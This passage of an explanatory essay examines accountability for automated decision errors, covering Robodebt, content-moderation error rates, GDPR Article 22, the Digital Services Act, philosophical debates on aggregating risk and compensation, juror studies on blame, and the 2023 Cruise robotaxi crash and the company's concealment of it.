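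Individual appeals exposed the flaw early. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not by itself prove a debt, and he repeated this in later cases. The tribunal did not publish such decisions. An appeal by the department might have produced a binding ruling, but the department did not appeal and kept using averaging for everyone else. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department reduced it to zero. Deanna Amato's case forced a public concession that November, and the government stopped relying on averaging alone.

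In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class settlement under which the government paid A$112 million on top of refunds. According to the court, the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission revealed that government lawyers had warned against averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. Class members used the new evidence to reopen their settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

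Taxpayers funded the compensation here too. The early appeals cancelled individual debts, and Amato's case stopped the practice. The royal commission found out who had known what. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current or former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct.

### Choosing which posts to get wrong

Social media companies make far more decisions than any benefits agency. The legal scholar evelyn douek argues in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) and *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) against thinking of content moderation as a series of small trials. Companies can't avoid errors at such a scale, so they choose which kind to make and how many.

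An appeal over a single post cannot settle whether a platform chose the right setting for its moderation software. Suppose that 10,000 of a million posts break a rule. At one setting, the software removes 9,000 of them along with 9,900 innocent posts. At a more cautious setting, it removes 6,000 of them and only 990 innocent posts. Choosing the second setting spares 8,910 innocent posts but leaves up 3,000 more that break the rule.

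YouTube made such a choice in the spring of 2020, when its human reviewers went home because of the pandemic and it let software remove more videos. According to its transparency report, it took down about 11.4 million videos in three months, roughly double the number in the previous three. Users appealed about 325,000 of the removals, or 3%, and YouTube restored about 160,000 videos. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about a quarter to a half. As in Eldridge's case, the same reversals can be presented as an error rate of 49% of appealed removals or 1.4% of all removals.

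Instead of ever more appeals, douek wants regulators to examine the decisions companies make beforehand. Companies would publish their plans for moderating content, separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who work on growth or lobby governments, and review groups of errors to find their causes. She does not propose abolishing appeals, but thinks they do little to improve the system and can give a false impression of accountability.

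One objection is that a low error rate does not help a shopkeeper who has lost the account she depended on for her income. Another is that outsiders reviewing a system depend heavily on what the company shows them, whereas a user whose post was wrongly removed has evidence of her own. In 2020, for example, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review such decisions. The Board asked for better detection as well as the return of the post. Meta changed its software, and in one month sent human reviewers thousands of posts that it would previously have removed automatically. This supports douek's view that the system was what needed fixing, but the Board came to examine it through an individual complaint. A third objection is that a government with power over a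 platform's error rates might use it to suppress speech it dislikes.

### Binary governance

Margot Kaminski, another American legal scholar, argues in *Binary Governance* (2019) that individual rights and oversight of the whole system depend on each other. She gives three reasons for regulating automated decisions: people deserve to be treated as individuals, they deserve an acceptable justification for what happens to them, and somebody has to correct error and bias. Rights to an explanation and an appeal serve the first two reasons best, while audits and impact assessments serve the third.

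Kaminski expects regulatory supervision and individual challenges each to fail if used alone. Regulators who supervise complex software usually need the company's cooperation, and may end up accepting its view of what is good enough. Individual challenges bring in evidence and pressure that the company doesn't control. But a person who receives an explanation can rarely tell whether the system treats other people the same way, and winning a case may change nothing for those other people.

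Robodebt and the veterans' board fit this argument. Carney's rulings did not affect the wider system because nobody had a duty to act on them, and the Board's quality review went wrong partly because the Board was accountable mainly to itself. Ames and colleagues likewise conclude that accuracy requires outside intervention as well as internal management. Having both does not guarantee accuracy, though. Michigan had appeals and a state auditor, and still accused tens of thousands of people before it stopped.

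### A right against automated decisions

The individual half of Kaminski's scheme appears in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. When the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

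Courts have made it fairly hard to avoid the right by claiming that a decision was not "solely" automated. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber's dismissal of several drivers for alleged fraud was automated, because the staff involved had done little more than a symbolic check. That December the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the scorer could say it had made no decision, and the lender could say it had made the decision without knowing how the score was produced.

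In February 2025 the same court considered the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result. The company does not have to hand over its algorithm, and it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the outcome. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the information and decide what to disclose to her.

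Such an explanation would have helped someone in Michigan discover that the agency had averaged their wages, but not how many other people's wages it had averaged. Article 22 sets no maximum error rate, although other parts of the GDPR require companies to assess the risks of high-risk processing in advance.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, holds online platforms to account for both single decisions and error rates. A platform must give reasons when it removes a post, and larger firms must let the user complain and can't leave the answer to software alone. The user can then go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. Platforms also have to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users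 in the EU must assess the risks their systems create, including risks to free expression, and pay for an independent audit every year.

The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million decisions by online platforms through the platforms' own systems in two years, and that the platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, about 30%. Many people evidently got their posts or accounts back. But the 30% covers only decisions that somebody challenged, so it is not the platforms' error rate. Some platforms have used successful appeals to calculate the error rates they publish, which has the same weakness. A company could lower such a rate by making it harder to appeal. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain or support their appeals properly.

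The independent bodies' figures can also be misleading. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, reported in September 2025 that more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions went against the platform. Many of those were defaults, in which the platform had not supplied the post, so nobody could judge whether removing it was a mistake.

The first yearly audits came out in late 2024 and found most of the large platforms in breach of at least one duty. Auditors mainly checked whether a company had the required procedures, and some reached no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. An audit can therefore confirm that a platform publishes an error rate without establishing that the rate is right or low enough, and the Act sets no maximum rate. To measure the rate accurately, reviewers independent of the platform would have to recheck a random sample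 of posts, including some that the software left up. If they found a fault, the platform would then have to reopen past decisions that shared it.

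## Whether a better average excuses a single harm

A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, and an agency can refund money it wrongly collected, but a crash or a missed cancer is harder to undo. A company whose machine causes that kind of harm may instead point to all the people the machine has helped. Philosophers disagree about whether that is an adequate answer to the person it harmed.

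### The case for the average

The simplest argument for using the AI system is that fewer people are harmed. In the scan example, keeping the human readers would protect the 25 people newly harmed by the system, but it would mean missing the cancers of 65 others, who have just as much to lose.

Many philosophers accept the conclusion but distrust adding up benefits and harms across people to reach it. If small benefits add up, sparing enough people a mild headache would outweigh saving someone's life. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism avoids this by comparing individual complaints one at a time. An action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people may reject a principle only because of how it affects them as individuals. A dying person's complaint is therefore compared with each headache sufferer's separately, and it is stronger every time.

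That seems to favour each of the 25, who lost as much as anyone. Johann Frick replies in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that we should consider what each person had reason to accept beforehand. In his main example, as Rüger sets it out in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. A safe vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. A risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Suppose that for one child, Ann, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The safe vaccine gives her 8, and the risky one an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine, and the same is true for every other child. Scanlon had previously judged such cases by their likely outcomes, but he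 changed his position and credited Frick.

The scan reader seems to fit this argument well. Beforehand, each of the 1,000 patients faced a 10% chance of a missed cancer with human readers and a 6% chance with the machine. If nobody could tell the patients apart in advance, all of them, including the 25, had reason to choose the machine.

### When some people's risk goes up

Hospitals can often tell which patients' cancers the machine is more likely to miss. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients are scanned on a brand of scanner that makes the machine less accurate. Human readers would miss 10 of those 100 cancers, and the machine misses 20. Among the other 900 patients, misses fall from 90 to 40. The total still falls from 100 to 60, but the risk of a missed cancer doubles for the 100 patients. The hospital could not honestly tell them that it had done what was best for each of them. If human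 readers read the scans from that brand and the machine read the rest, the hospital would miss only 50 cancers in all.

Other transfers of risk are harder to remove. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines robotaxis whose affluent passengers never die, while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, roughly 7,500 of them pedestrians, so total deaths would fall to around 22,500, all of them pedestrians. Someone who both walks and rides might be safer overall, but someone who only walks would be three times as likely to die, for other people's benefit. Frick's argument gives that person no reason to accept the cars.

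Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, wants a principle for distributing risk fairly alongside the aim of reducing deaths and injuries. Koopman and Widen add that risk can pass between generations. Testing immature self-driving cars endangers people now so that later road users will be safer, and anyone killed in a test gets none of the benefit.

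Rüger's deeper objection is that ignorance can hide a difference without removing it. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and will either kill the one in the weakest box or permanently disfigure the other 25. If you can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualism requires you to save her, because nobody else stands to lose as much. If the boxes are opaque, letting the villain kill whoever is in the weakest box gives each hostage slightly better prospects, so Frick's approach permits it. Rüger finds no reason why making the glass opaque should change what you may do.

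Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, offers a compromise. Suppose a dust cloud will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians. If it will kill whoever has a certain genetic predisposition, one particular person is already certain to die, and Steuwer gives that person's complaint its full weight even though nobody yet knows who it is. If a roulette wheel will pick the victim at random, no particular person is certain to die beforehand, so Steuwer discounts each person's complaint according to their chance of being picked.

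A scan reader that always gives the same answer to the same image is more like the gene case than the wheel case. Once the hospital has taken the scan, whether the machine will find the tumour is already settled, and the 6% reflects the doctors' uncertainty. Car crashes depend much more on chance encounters. On Steuwer's view, patients whose tumours the machine is bound to miss may have a full complaint against using it. But patients whose tumours are too faint for any human reader to see have an equally strong complaint against keeping the human readers.

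When the harms on both sides are equally serious, some contractualists let numbers break the tie. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, uses the example of ambulances, which may speed because they save more lives than they take. The same reasoning supports a machine that misses fewer cancers than people do, but not one that misses more cancers and gives everyone quicker results. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, suspects that many such principles amount to aggregation, and that the rest would forbid almost any activity that puts others at risk. Breaking ties by numbers does look a lot like aggregation, though it applies only when the harms are equally serious.

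### One injurer and one victim

In *The Idea of Private Law* (1995), the legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib argues that corrective justice concerns the relationship between one injurer and one victim, so a court should consider only what happened between them. The idea comes from Aristotle, who wrote that it makes no difference whether a good man has cheated a bad one or a bad man a good one. A fleet of self-driving cars that has saved a thousand lives is in the position of Aristotle's good man, because the benefit to the people it saved does nothing for the pedestrian it hit.

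The best reply is that corrective justice applies only when someone has been wronged. Weinrib thinks negligence fits the theory and strict liability does not, because someone who took reasonable care has not wronged the person they hurt. A hospital that switched to a better reader after checking it for blind spots may not have wronged any of the 25. Weinrib's theory rules out "we helped other people" as an excuse, but it doesn't show that the hospital needs an excuse. The error rate still partly determines whether it was reasonable to use the machine at all.

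### Owing money without having done wrong

A person can be right to risk a harm and still owe compensation if it occurs. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock in Duluth during a violent storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. Minnesota's Supreme Court held that the crew had acted prudently but that the ship's owner had to pay, because the ship had been saved at the dock owners' expense. The maker of a better-than-human machine may likewise be right to sell it and still owe money to the people it injures. No-fault schemes similarly compensate injured people without requiring proof that anyone acted wrongly.

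Endörfer argues that Frick's approach can't explain this duty. Jeb, a farmer who never flies, loses an arm to debris from a passing aircraft. His lifetime risk of this was one in a million, and it would take $500,000 to make up for the loss. Before the accident, 50 cents was worth as much to him, on average, as a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000. If only people's prospects beforehand matter, the airlines could give everyone under the flight path 50 cents and owe Jeb nothing after the accident, which Endörfer calls callous.

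The hospital could do the same by paying $25 to each of 200,000 people it scans. This would cost $5 million, as much as paying $200,000 to each of the 25 whose cancers were missed. The hospital would never have to find out who those 25 were, but each of them would get only $25.

One natural reply is that most people would rather have insurance against a disaster than a little cash. Endörfer answers that a large enough payment, perhaps $10,000, would change their minds, and that the extra cost might be small for each person who contributes. The claim about cost is weak. In Endörfer's example, ten million people are at risk and about ten are harmed. Paying the victims would cost $5 million, while paying everyone at risk $10,000 would cost $100 billion. If 100 million passengers shared the bill, each would owe five cents to pay the victims or $1,000 to pay everyone at risk, which seems a good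 enough reason to prefer insurance.

Endörfer proposes judging a risky activity by its foreseeable victims and permitting it if they get enough compensation. Compensation can be enough for an injured arm, but no payment makes up for a death, so Endörfer accepts that planes might have to stop flying over houses. Some acts also remain impermissible even if the victims are paid, such as shooting at strangers' legs. A maker that knows of a cheap fix but keeps paying claims instead is uncomfortably close to that kind of act.

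### What jurors punish

Deciding whether a fix is worth its cost requires putting a price on a small reduction in risk. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, explains how economists do this. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $910 a year for a job that adds a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. This figure is called the value of a statistical life, and American transport officials were using it at the time to decide which safety rules were worth their cost.

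Jurors seem to dislike companies that make similar calculations. In an experiment reported in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a car-accident case and varied whether and how the company had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against its benefits. The published abstract reports that even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. A working-paper version makes the stronger claim that such analyses made them more frequent. Companies that placed a higher value on life faced larger penalties, apparently because jurors used the figure as a starting point for the award.

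If real jurors behave like this, a company has reason not to estimate how many people its product will kill. Viscusi blames fear of jurors' reactions for General Motors' later neglect of safety analysis. That explanation is plausible but hard to prove. Viscusi (2002) found that awards also varied with how the company's analysis was presented at trial.

The jurors may not be entirely wrong, however. Viscusi's examples include a $250 million punitive award against Chrysler, later thrown out on appeal, after a six-year-old fell from a minivan whose rear door had opened in a crash. Chrysler thought the latch posed no significant risk, and fixing it would have cost $100,000 plus 50 cents a van, or $600,000 for a million vans. If a life is valued at $9.1 million, the repair was worthwhile if it had a one-in-fifteen chance of saving one person. The family's lawyers also accused Chrysler of hiding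 the defect, so the jury could have been punishing a bad calculation or a cover-up.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun finds the experiment's result unsurprising after the uproar over the Ford Pinto. Ford had rejected an $11 safety change to the car on cost-benefit grounds.

### Whom people blame

Driverless systems often share control with a human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2020), Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame in invented cases where a car with a main driver and a backup driver killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both a person and a machine made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person. Awad and colleagues therefore worried that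 juries would be too lenient on faulty software. Koopman and Widen want to prevent this shift of blame onto the human, known as a moral crumple zone.

Telling people the error rate can change their verdict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 American adults judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as a brain bleed. When an AI had also missed it, half of the participants sided with the patient. That fell to a third among those who also learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "all clear" results that are wrong. Perhaps they reasoned that the abnormality must be hard to see if such a reliable tool had missed it.

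The choice of error rate could matter a great deal. If the machine in the scan example reads 200,000 scans and misses 60 of 1,000 cancers, it misses 6% of cancers, but only about 0.03% of its "all clear" results are wrong. A defence lawyer would prefer to quote the smaller figure. The experiment also concerned the doctor's liability, so it doesn't show that a good error rate would help the company that made the AI.

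How the radiologist works also matters. The same team surveyed 282 mock jurors in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*. Nearly 75% thought a radiologist who missed the problem after looking at the scan once had failed in their duty, but only 53% thought so if the radiologist had looked twice. The patient's injury was the same in both cases, so these mock jurors, at least, were judging the care behind a single decision as well as its result.

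Tacconelli and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note earlier American evidence that jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. If that leads doctors to follow it, patients harmed by mistaken advice may find it harder to prove that anyone was careless.

### How much safer than people?

The study by Liu and colleagues that Koopman and Widen cite surveyed 499 people. One group judged how acceptable various death rates would be for self-driving cars, and the other did the same for human-driven cars. The estimate of four to five times as safe came from comparing the two groups' answers. About half of the respondents wanted the hundredfold improvement over the risk on the roads at the time.

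Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) looked for the reasons behind such demands in *How safe is safe enough?*. In a representative survey of American adults, with 1,745 usable responses, only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The typical respondent also thought two-thirds of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. That belief could be reasonable, because a few terrible drivers can make most people better than average. A second survey therefore asked 896 people to rank themselves against other drivers, and the typical person claimed to be safer than 76% of them.

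Shariff and colleagues then tried to correct this overconfidence. They told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their own ranking from 73% to 61% on average and became less demanding about human drivers, but not significantly less demanding about self-driving cars. Overall, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, compared with 68% for a human driver.

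People may also especially resent harm from something meant to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe a study by Koehler and Gershoff in which participants chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing over one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They accepted nearly twice the total risk to avoid the tiny chance of being hurt by the vaccine. Rejecting the scan reader because of the 25 would be a similar choice.

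These surveys help predict whether people will use a machine, but they can't show whether its makers treat anyone unjustly. A demand based on a mistake, such as an inflated view of one's own driving, matters little morally. The extra demand on machines remained after the correction in the third study, so it may rest on a real reason, such as not wanting to give up control, or on another bias. The answers also concern hypothetical rides, and a passenger's willingness to accept a risk doesn't show whether a pedestrian should have to accept it.

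### The Cruise crash

In July 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise ran newspaper advertisements calling humans terrible drivers. On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car and fled. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

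A human driver could easily have hit the pedestrian too, but an attentive one would probably have stopped to see what had happened. In its recall filing that November, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fault that rare would hardly affect the fleet's crash rate, but Cruise still recalled all 950 of its cars to fix it with a software update.

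Cruise left the dragging out of its early statements to the press and its first written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the video it first saw ended when the car stopped. Cruise said it had played the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. It also found that the company's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting reports that their car, not the human driver, had caused the crash.

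On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA over its disclosures. It also admitted to federal prosecutors to filing a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. According to news reports, it settled with the injured woman for $8 million to $12 million.

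The DMV cited both the crash and Cruise's concealment, so nobody can say for certain whether Cruise would have lost its permits over the crash alone. Waymo promptly reported that its car had hit a child in Santa Monica and kept operating, but her injuries were minor and Waymo had a much longer safety record. Cruise's concealment was wrong whatever its crash rate was, because it kept regulators from judging whether the cars were safe.

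General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had been losing around $2 billion a year before the crash, so it might have closed anyway, but it had also gone more than a year without carrying passengers in driverless cars while Waymo expanded.
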